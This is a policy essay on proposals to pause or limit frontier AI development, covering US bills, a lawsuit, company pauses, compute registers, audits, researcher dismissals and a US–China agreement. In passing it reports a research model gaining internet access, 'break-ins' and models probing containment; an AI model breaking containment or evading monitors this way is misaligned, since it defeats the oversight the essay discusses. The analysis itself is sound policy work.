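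This criticism is persuasive. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke of AI's potential for medical breakthroughs, but a ban on any model able to deceive people could cover almost every capable chatbot. Banning possession could even affect someone who has downloaded an open-weight model to a home computer. The bill's two parts also conflict. If the precursor ban stayed in force after the pause, the new department could charter companies to build advanced AI, but almost any model they wanted to build would still be unlawful.

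The department's power to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities offers one way to reconcile the two parts. A developer might keep a model after showing that the listed traits had been removed. This would be very hard to prove with current methods, because a model may retain an ability that it doesn't display in tests. Legislators could fix the definition more simply by setting a level for each trait and banning only models that exceed those levels in standard tests. The ban would then depend on the quality of the tests, but an engineer could at least find out whether a model was legal.

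The bill attracted some support inside the industry. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes endorsements from a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group for stronger safeguards, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". The bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins," and even the new Democratic majorities would need his signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

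### Casar's ban on recursive self-improvement

In early November, the day after METR published its assessment of Anthropic's faster progress, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X. He then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against self-improvement would be a priority in the new Congress and might win Republican votes. He suggested that the ban should last "until we have better control on the situation", so he seems to want a ban on self-improvement that lawmakers could later lift.

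A ban on recursive self-improvement could take effect earlier than a ban on superintelligence, because officials would not have to wait for a model with extreme abilities. But they would need a definition of recursive self-improvement. When asked in an interview how the ban would work, Casar pointed to his bill with Sanders, which mentions the term only once and does not define it.

A moratorium on self-improving AI is hard to define because AI's involvement in research is a matter of degree. Amodei notes that developers have used models for years for routine tasks such as filtering data and making chip calculations more efficient. He thinks no company should attempt full self-improvement, and he would use a waiting period to draw the line.

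Lawmakers could instead require people to make certain decisions, such as approving the design of each large training run. Compliance would be easy to check on paper, but staff could approve whatever the model suggested. A limit on the share of research that AI leads would be harder to meet through formal approval alone. Anthropic put its own share at 26% in August, so a limit of 20% would have required it to return some work to people. But Anthropic produced that figure itself, and another developer could count differently. The narrow bill would be no clearer than the broad one unless it settled such details.

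### The November lawsuit

On 12 November, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They asked a court in San Francisco to impose a moratorium on further development of the most advanced models. Their case relies on California's laws against unfair business practices, and they cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

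These laws are broad, and a judge who finds a practice unfair can order a company to stop it. Such an order could cover training and internal use without a new statute. But private plaintiffs in California must normally show that they have already lost money or property because of the unfair practice, and these nonprofits are most concerned about future harm. The companies can also reply that executives who warn about the technology are describing future systems or rivals' systems, not admitting that their own conduct is unlawful.

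No ruling in the suit is known. Even a sympathetic judge would have trouble writing an order to pause development, because the judge would have to define which models count as the most advanced and what would let development resume. Legislators have not managed to settle either question. The order would also bind only the defendants, so other developers could continue. If the suit gets far enough, it may have more effect by forcing the companies to hand over internal documents about risk.

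### The company pauses of 2026

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). A broader pause followed from 20 September to 1 October, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the changes that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

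OpenAI's September pause shows that a leading developer can stop its most important work at short notice and restart it within two weeks. The pause had a clear purpose, since OpenAI knew what had gone wrong and could change its systems to prevent a repeat. The pause's effect on the pace of research is unknown. When OpenAI restricted one group of models in August, other work took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so a pause that covers only the strongest models can leave most of a developer's chips in use.

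Anthropic's delay had no such trigger. Lotz reports that the company postponed pretraining its next model mainly for more time to secure the weights and improve its alignment work, and that Amodei was willing to postpone it further if necessary. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. The delay was at least six weeks, but smaller-scale research continued.

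The AI Futures Project estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. It expects Anthropic's 14-day waiting period to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, if the company keeps to it as progress accelerates. The waiting period restricts what researchers can use each time a better model arrives, whereas the training delay happens once and lets them continue their other work.

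Researchers can use those six weeks to find better training methods. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, a run that starts six weeks late will be about 1.2 times as efficient as it would have been. Staff can also use the chips reserved for the run for experiments, and improve existing models with more reinforcement learning. Anthropic mainly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers during the extra six weeks. If that model made research 5% to 8% faster than the alternatives, doing without it for 42 days would set progress back by 2 to 3 days, which matches the group's estimate. Stopping all research for six weeks would have set progress back by nearly six weeks.

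The estimate measures only speed. The delay may still reduce risk if Anthropic uses it to prevent theft of the weights or train the model more carefully.

### The argument for a pause

The argument for a pause rests on a forecast that developers could soon build AI that people can't control. Supporters need only show that the chance of this is substantial. The Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the Sanders bill went further, calling catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current course. Someone who put the chance at 5% could still favour a pause if its downsides were small enough.

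Supporters must also show that learning to make such AI safe will take longer than building it. Lifland thinks that many years of slower progress are necessary and that researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. Amodei believes that developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz agrees that existing safeguards solve most problems with today's systems but doubts that careful management will be enough for much stronger ones.

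The break-ins of 2026 offer evidence for both sides. They had practical causes, such as poor isolation from the internet, which a careful company can fix. But developers that made those mistakes with current models may not be ready for models that actively look for weaknesses. The two sides disagree about whether a few months would help mainly because neither can yet measure how close researchers are to a solution.

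The case for a moratorium also assumes that people would use the time well. OpenAI did so in September, when it had a specific fault to repair. A long pause would need similarly specific goals, because a laboratory could not tell from "make superintelligence safe" what it had to finish before restarting. Researchers could study existing models in much more depth during a pause, although some problems may appear only in stronger ones.

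Finally, the pause must actually delay dangerous AI, and its benefits must exceed its costs. Most objections concern these two points.

### Catch-up growth after a pause

Opponents argue that developers would quickly make up for lost time after a pause, because chipmakers would keep producing chips and researchers would keep finding better methods in the meantime. Developers could then train a far stronger model at once, without having seen the weaker ones that would normally come in between. A pause could therefore make progress more sudden without slowing it much.

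The size of the jump depends on what the pause stops. If the stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold, effective training compute, the product of the two, grows about 20-fold a year. The table shows the effect of a one-year pause if growth then returned to its old rate.

| What the pause stops | Effective compute available for the first run afterwards | Lasting delay |
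|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 20 times as much as a year earlier | Close to none |
| Large runs and research on algorithms | 3.3 times as much | About 7 months |
| Large runs, research on algorithms and growth in chips | The same amount | 12 months |

These figures are rough. Some research depends on large training runs, so stopping the runs would also slow algorithmic progress. Investors might buy fewer chips if developers couldn't use them for training, although developers would still want chips to serve customers. Both effects would make the delay longer than the table shows.

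The catch-up objection is therefore strong against a pause on large training runs alone, but weak against one that also covers research and chips. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would cover systems above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so researchers could probably keep developing algorithms on smaller ones. Sanders' data centre moratorium would limit growth in chips. If Congress adopted both, the delay would be longer than under either alone, but developers could still build data centres abroad.

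Governments could also avoid a jump by ending the pause in stages. For example, they could allow developers to increase effective training compute fourfold every six months. A developer with 20 times as much available would then take more than a year to use it all, and researchers could study each new generation of models before the next.

### Advantage to rivals

A national pause does not stop foreign developers. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good*, objects that China is not slowing down. Casar acknowledges that some people in the technology industry oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

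Going by the AI Futures Project's estimates of the American lead, the United States could pause alone for a few months and stay ahead of China, but not for the many years that Lifland considers necessary. He accepts that a pause that long would probably require an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause first, partly to show China that it is serious.

That plan risks losing some of the lead for the chance of an agreement. Amodei and Mowshowitz favour tighter controls on chip exports, which would give the United States more time whether or not talks succeed. The Sanders and Casar bill would direct the government to seek a worldwide ban on superintelligence, but its domestic pause would begin before any other country had agreed.

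Companies face the same problem with each other. According to Sanders' office, Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined, and Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. A government can meet part of that condition by binding all domestic developers at once. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is therefore more optimistic about domestic regulation than about international restraint, though fairly pessimistic about both. It adds that political will could change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world.

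### Lost benefits and state power

A pause would delay any benefits of better models. Amodei entered the field because he hoped AI would speed up medical research, and he cites AI's benefits as one reason not to stop. People could still use existing models during most of the proposed pauses, but some patients would die before a delayed treatment arrived.

Whether a pause would save lives overall depends on how much it reduces the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a one-year pause reduced the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one percentage point. With about 8 billion people alive, it would save 80 million lives on average. Roughly 60 million people die each year from all causes, so the pause would save more lives than the delayed AI could have, even if that AI could have prevented every one of those deaths. If the pause reduced the risk by only a hundredth as much, it would save 800,000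 lives on average, and better medicine from AI might save more. Nobody can estimate the reduction reliably, and a pause that ended in a sudden jump in AI capabilities could increase the risk.

A moratorium also gives officials power over AI, and they may be reluctant to give it up. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, one department would decide who can build advanced AI and would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. An administration could favour friendly companies or keep the best models for its own security agencies. Trump has called international efforts a "globalist scheme to control" AI, but his own administration's treatment of Anthropic shows why people might not want officials to have more power.

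Supporters can answer that unrestricted development also concentrates power in the few companies that can afford it. Sanders said Congress "cannot let a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules". The AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 includes spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Congress could reduce the danger further by applying the same limits to government projects, letting courts review decisions, and making the department's emergency powers expire unless legislators renew them. A pause that exempted the military would concentrate power the most, because the state would then be the only developer still advancing.

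### Earlier moratoria in science and weapons testing

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria could gain new resistance to antibiotics. Scientists widely respected the request. At a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, they agreed to resume most of the work under safety measures that were stricter for riskier experiments, and the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines the following year.

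That pause was narrow and lasted less than a year, and scientists could see how it would end. Relatively few laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on public money, and no large industry was yet racing to sell the results. Scientists could also test some of the precautions, such as using weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. Frontier AI also has few leading developers, but they have private funding and strong competitors, and they have no safeguard equivalent to the weakened bacteria.

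In October 2014, the US government paused new grants for gain-of-function research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, but officials later exempted about half of them. It ended in December 2017, when the government adopted a process for reviewing risky projects individually. The pause lasted three years because officials controlled the funding, but it did not bind privately funded or foreign laboratories. A similar condition on federal grants would hardly affect OpenAI or Anthropic.

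Nuclear testing offers a closer parallel to competition between states. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. France, which had not joined them, tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. The Soviet Union carried out dozens of tests that autumn, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. Its weapons designers had kept working during the moratorium, so they had new bombs ready to test, much as AI researchers would have new methods ready after a pause on training runs.

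The treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them fairly easily, but testing continued underground. In 1992 Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium on American tests. Presidents extended it, and the country went more than three decades without another explosive test. The Cold War was over by then, and the United States had already carried out more than 1,000 tests and could maintain its weapons with simulations and laboratory work, so it gave up relatively little by stopping. An AI developer that stopped today would lose the models it expects to earn the most from.

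## Enforcing limits at home and across borders

A developer or a country can ignore a limit on AI if nobody else can find out. The 1963 ban on nuclear tests raised the same problem.

The information an inspector needs depends on the limit. To enforce a ceiling on the size of training runs, an inspector only needs to know how many operations each run used. To enforce a cap on research computing, the inspector needs to know what all of a developer's chips were doing and for whom. To enforce a waiting period, the inspector needs to know when the model's weights last changed and what staff have used the model for since then.

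### Registers and computing records

The existence of a large data centre is the easiest thing to check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a register of every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. Owners would need approval to move the chips.

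Intelligence services can probably find a site with 10,000 such chips from its buildings and power use. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether sites with 1,000 could be found, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only one company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them.

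A register shows where computing power is, but not what it is used for. To find that out, inspectors need the developer's records of which programs ran on which chips. They could compare these records with the site's power use and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the programs to see whether the results match.

This works well for a large training run, in which thousands of chips exchange data constantly for weeks. Running a finished model requires much less communication between chips, at least with the methods of 2025. Inspectors could require a data centre to use connections that are fast enough to serve customers but too slow to train a large model. Chips that reliably report their own use would reduce the need for visits, but Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop chips that a competent government could not tamper with.

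### Why research is harder to spot than training

An AI agent doing research uses chips in much the same way as an agent working for a customer, because both run a finished model that reads text and writes code. If an engineer at a bank and an engineer at Anthropic asked the same model to fix similar programs, an inspector measuring power use and network traffic could not tell which request helped to build the next model. The inspector would have to know who sent each request and why. Experiments are easier to recognise because they involve training, but many are small, and a developer can spread them across several sites.

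Customers' bills are one way to check how a developer uses its chips. Suppose a developer reports that 70,000 of its 100,000 chips serve customers, but its paid traffic would need only 50,000. The developer would have to explain the other 20,000. Some might serve free users or be spare capacity for busy hours, and others might be doing research. The check would fail if a friendly start-up paid for the traffic and passed the results back to the developer.

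To enforce a waiting period, inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one number in the file. This would establish when the wait began. Access logs could then show who had used the model, though work logged as "safety testing" might be something else.

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for running them to advance superintelligence much, so they focused on training. They warned that once AI could substantially automate its own development, inspectors would also have to monitor how people used finished models. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research in August 2026, which suggests that this harder kind of monitoring is already becoming necessary.

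### Audits, embedded evaluators and whistleblowers

| Means | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Undeclared data centres and missing chips | Small clusters, and what any chip is doing |
| Computing records | Large training runs | Research that the developer labels as something else |
| Audit | Records that conflict with bills or power use | Consistent false records, and changes between visits |
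| Embedded evaluator | Mislabelled projects and early use of a new model | Projects that staff keep from the evaluator |
| Whistleblower | Deliberate deception | Violations that few people know about |

Auditors review work after the fact, which is a serious weakness when a few months of research can produce a much stronger model. SB 27's outside verification would not begin until 18 months after its main limits. An embedded evaluator can ask about a suspicious project the same day. Parekh, a former Goldman Sachs analyst, compares Amodei's version of embedded evaluation to bank supervision, in which examiners work on site.

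American meat producers can't slaughter animals unless a federal inspector is present, which gives them a strong incentive to let the inspector in. A similar rule for AI would forbid a developer from continuing a frontier training run while it denied an evaluator access.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a company has hidden, but they risk their careers. Scher and colleagues would void any contract that stops them from reporting violations, and would prohibit retaliation, including the cancellation of visas. Visa protection matters because many of the industry's researchers are foreign-born. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading developers employ about 5,000 technical staff, so a large secret project would have many potential witnesses. If AI agents took over most of the work, the same project might need only a handful of people.

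### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Even an evaluator based inside the company depends on employees to explain its records. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of how freely employees can give those explanations.

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni about a week before they published a letter of protest on 8 October. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang managed programmes on the safety team.

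ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company denied that it had fired them over safety concerns or for speaking out. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not link the dismissals to METR or give details of the violations.

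The researchers gave separate explanations. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang said the company had cited her access to an executive's email. According to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, she had received that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. The letter says she then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

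Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, including by keeping their written reasoning readable to people. He said that senior staff knew about this work and that he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents. All three denied leaking information to the press about OpenAI's Astra model.

OpenAI had a legitimate interest in controlling this information. An outside evaluator may see trade secrets and security weaknesses, and executives will restrict access if they don't trust their own staff to handle them properly. But the letter says that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation. If so, Korbak could have broken a rule without knowing it, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of its policies as clear. Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its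 evidence and the researchers have their own reputations to defend.

The dismissals may discourage cooperation whichever account is accurate. An employee who doesn't know why a colleague lost his job after months of talking to METR has good reason to tell METR less. The three researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving evaluators less access, although Altman had promised on 12 September that evaluators would get access similar to an employee's.

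Written rules on what staff may share would help both sides. Lawmakers could go further and give evaluators their own right to read records and interview employees, as bank examiners have. They could also forbid companies from punishing anyone for answering truthfully. Evaluators would then rely less on a single contact whom the company could fire.

### The American lead over China

American inspectors have no right to enter Chinese laboratories, so American limits leave Chinese developers free to continue. How much this matters depends on how far Chinese developers are behind American ones. The AI Futures Project puts the gap at four to eight months. In November, Parekh put it at three to six months and expected it to grow to nine as the United States tightened its controls. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives nine months as the upper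 end.

Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so open-weight models trail the American frontier by about as much as Chinese models do. If a law kept a dangerous ability out of American products, anyone might still be able to download a model with that ability within a year.

The gap in computing power is much wider. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a November report for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated that it had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, and expected it to stay far behind until at least 2028.

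One site is a poor measure of a whole country, but chip production also suggests that China is behind. Huawei designs China's leading AI chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expected Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each one is weaker. They thought export controls made Huawei unlikely to catch up by 2030.

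### Smuggling, rented chips and distillation

China's models are closer to the frontier than one would expect from its chip industry alone. Parekh attributes this to American technology: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, and the answers of American models, which the companies use to train their own models (distillation).

A smuggler can buy chips through a company in a third country and send them on to China. A register of serial numbers would make missing chips easier to notice. Renting computing power from foreign data centres is simpler, because the chips never enter China. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) relays a South China Morning Post report that Chinese companies' remote access to foreign data centres was equivalent to 1 million H100 chips in 2026 and would reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Export controls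 that cover only the delivery of chips would not restrict these rentals.

A developer can look for distillation by flagging accounts that ask suspiciously many questions, but a rival can spread its questions across many accounts or buy access through a reseller. Tighter chip controls also make distillation more attractive, since copying an ability takes less computing power than discovering how to produce it.

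According to Parekh, the US government and the American laboratories moved to close all three routes in November. If they succeed, the American lead should grow, and the United States could slow down for longer without losing it. Chinese companies will also have more reason to buy from Huawei, which could make them less dependent on American technology in the long run.

### What a US-only slowdown would do to the lead

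If every American developer stopped improving its models for six or twelve months while Chinese developers kept advancing at the frontier's usual pace, the American lead would shrink by one month for each month of the pause.

They might advance more slowly because there would be fewer new American ideas and models to copy. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the frontier stopped moving. Together, these estimates imply a third to two thirds of the usual pace. The table uses one half.

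| Lead at the start | 6-month stop, China at full pace | 6-month stop, China at half pace | 12-month stop, China at full pace | 12-month stop, China at half pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | China 2 months ahead | US 1 month ahead | China 8 months ahead | China 2 months ahead |
| 6 months | Level | US 3 months ahead | China 6 months ahead | Level |
| 9 months | US 3 months ahead | US 6 months ahead | China 3 months ahead | US 3 months ahead |

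The United States is still ahead or level after a six-month stop in five of the six cases, but after a twelve-month stop it is ahead in only one. If American developers worked at half speed instead of stopping, and Chinese developers lost half as much from having less to copy, the slowdown could last twice as long with the same result.

The full-pace columns may be closer to the truth at first, because Chinese companies could spend the early months copying American models already on sale. Their own AI agents could also speed up their research beyond the pace assumed in the table. But American developers would still have far more chips when they resumed, so they could probably regain some of the lost ground.

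### A proposed agreement between the United States and China

Scher and colleagues also expect that a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China without enforcement in other countries might gain a couple of years. They therefore propose a global coalition under an executive council that would initially consist of the United States and China.

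| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations | No approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Advance report, approved methods only, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Forbidden, apart from specific exemptions |
| Further training of an older model above 10<sup>23</sup> | Forbidden, apart from specific exemptions |

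The ceiling is a hundredth of California's threshold and lower than the training compute of DeepSeek's V3. Anyone training another model with as much compute as V3 would need an exemption, which might cover uses such as medicine or self-driving cars.

Countries would have 120 days to move all clusters above the 16-chip limit into declared sites. If inspectors could not verify what a site's chips were doing, its owner would have to switch them off. Sixteen H100 chips would need about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, so a small undeclared cluster would be of little use for a forbidden run.

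That margin would disappear if researchers kept finding more efficient methods. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, after three years 16 chips could do the work of about 3,500 today. The agreement would therefore also prohibit or closely monitor research into better general-purpose training methods and more efficient AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. Officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations.

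Restricting research is the most intrusive part of the plan and probably the hardest to enforce, because an idea for a better algorithm can start with a few people and ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues recognise this and dislike such restrictions, but see no way to stop progress by controlling chips alone.

Either council member could request a surprise inspection, but both would have to approve it, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. Once an inspection was approved, the suspected country would have to grant access within 24 hours. A veto would arouse suspicion, and each government could still use satellites and informants, but neither would have a guaranteed right to inspect the other's laboratories.

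Penalties would begin with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, the agreement would permit cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes against a project aimed at superintelligence, even in a country that had never joined. The attacker would have to explain its purpose publicly and stop once the threat had ended. Authorising strikes might deter a secret project, but a strike based on faulty intelligence could start a war, particularly if the suspected country had nuclear weapons.

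The restrictions could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting them that include a years-long record of solving alignment problems and broad agreement that the methods work on superintelligence. They also plan for a country joining, building up its chip industry and then leaving. Both council members would have to approve sales of chipmaking equipment, and they could limit how many chips the world produces each year. But a country that left would still have its existing data centres and could quickly begin a large training run.

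### Smaller steps towards coordination

| Measure | Who takes part | What it limits | How others could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed agreement | United States and China first, then other countries | Training, research and chips | Inspectors, chip monitoring and intelligence |
| Amodei's plan | Democratic countries first, then China | Models whose abilities outrun their safeguards | Embedded evaluators and outside tests at home; methods for China not specified |
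| Incident hotline | United States and China | Nothing | Each side relies on the other's reports |
| Manchester Compact | Britain hopes for agreement through the G20 | Human control over AI systems; no ceiling on abilities | Independent experts, with details still to come |

Amodei considered limits on research computing in September, but according to Parekh he now prefers to block models that reach certain abilities without adequate safety and security. This approach would reward developers for making their models safer, but it is harder to verify in another country than a computing limit, because inspectors need access to a model to test it and don't need that access to count chips.

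Amodei's plan would keep American chips away from China during the talks, while Scher and colleagues would offer supervised access to chips as a reason to join. Amodei's approach protects the lead if the talks fail, but gives China less to gain from them. Altman and Brockman published a proposal on the same day as Amodei's November essay. They called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but Parekh notes that they named no government role and no means of enforcement.

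The hotline and the Manchester Compact require much less, so governments can accept them sooner. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the test ban. A hotline for AI incidents could also give officials some practice in dealing with each other. The Compact could do more if its members agreed on common incident reports and accepted foreign experts. Scher and colleagues also suggest starting with transparency and building up to a full agreement.

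### Whether the United States can spend its lead on caution

Scher and colleagues believe unilateral limits fail because the danger comes from whoever builds superintelligence first. If making it safe takes decades, a six-month pause by the most cautious country mostly changes who builds it. Amodei, who is more hopeful about making AI safe, wants developers to slow down without stopping. On that view, a lead of several months is useful because it gives them time they would not have in a closer race.

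The objection to unilateral limits is convincing for a pause of a year or more, because the United States would probably lose its lead. It is weak for a delay of a few weeks, which would be shorter than any published estimate of that lead.

The value of a delay also depends on how developers and officials use it. Better security should come first, because a thief who copied the weights of the best American model could quickly eliminate the American lead. Officials could also use the time to test registers and inspections on American companies. Any agreement with China would need such methods, and Chinese negotiators would have little reason to trust a system that the United States had never tried at home.

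Congress could reduce the risk further by writing a limit that expires if the lead falls below, say, three months. Officials would first need a better way to measure the lead, since current estimates range from three to nine months.
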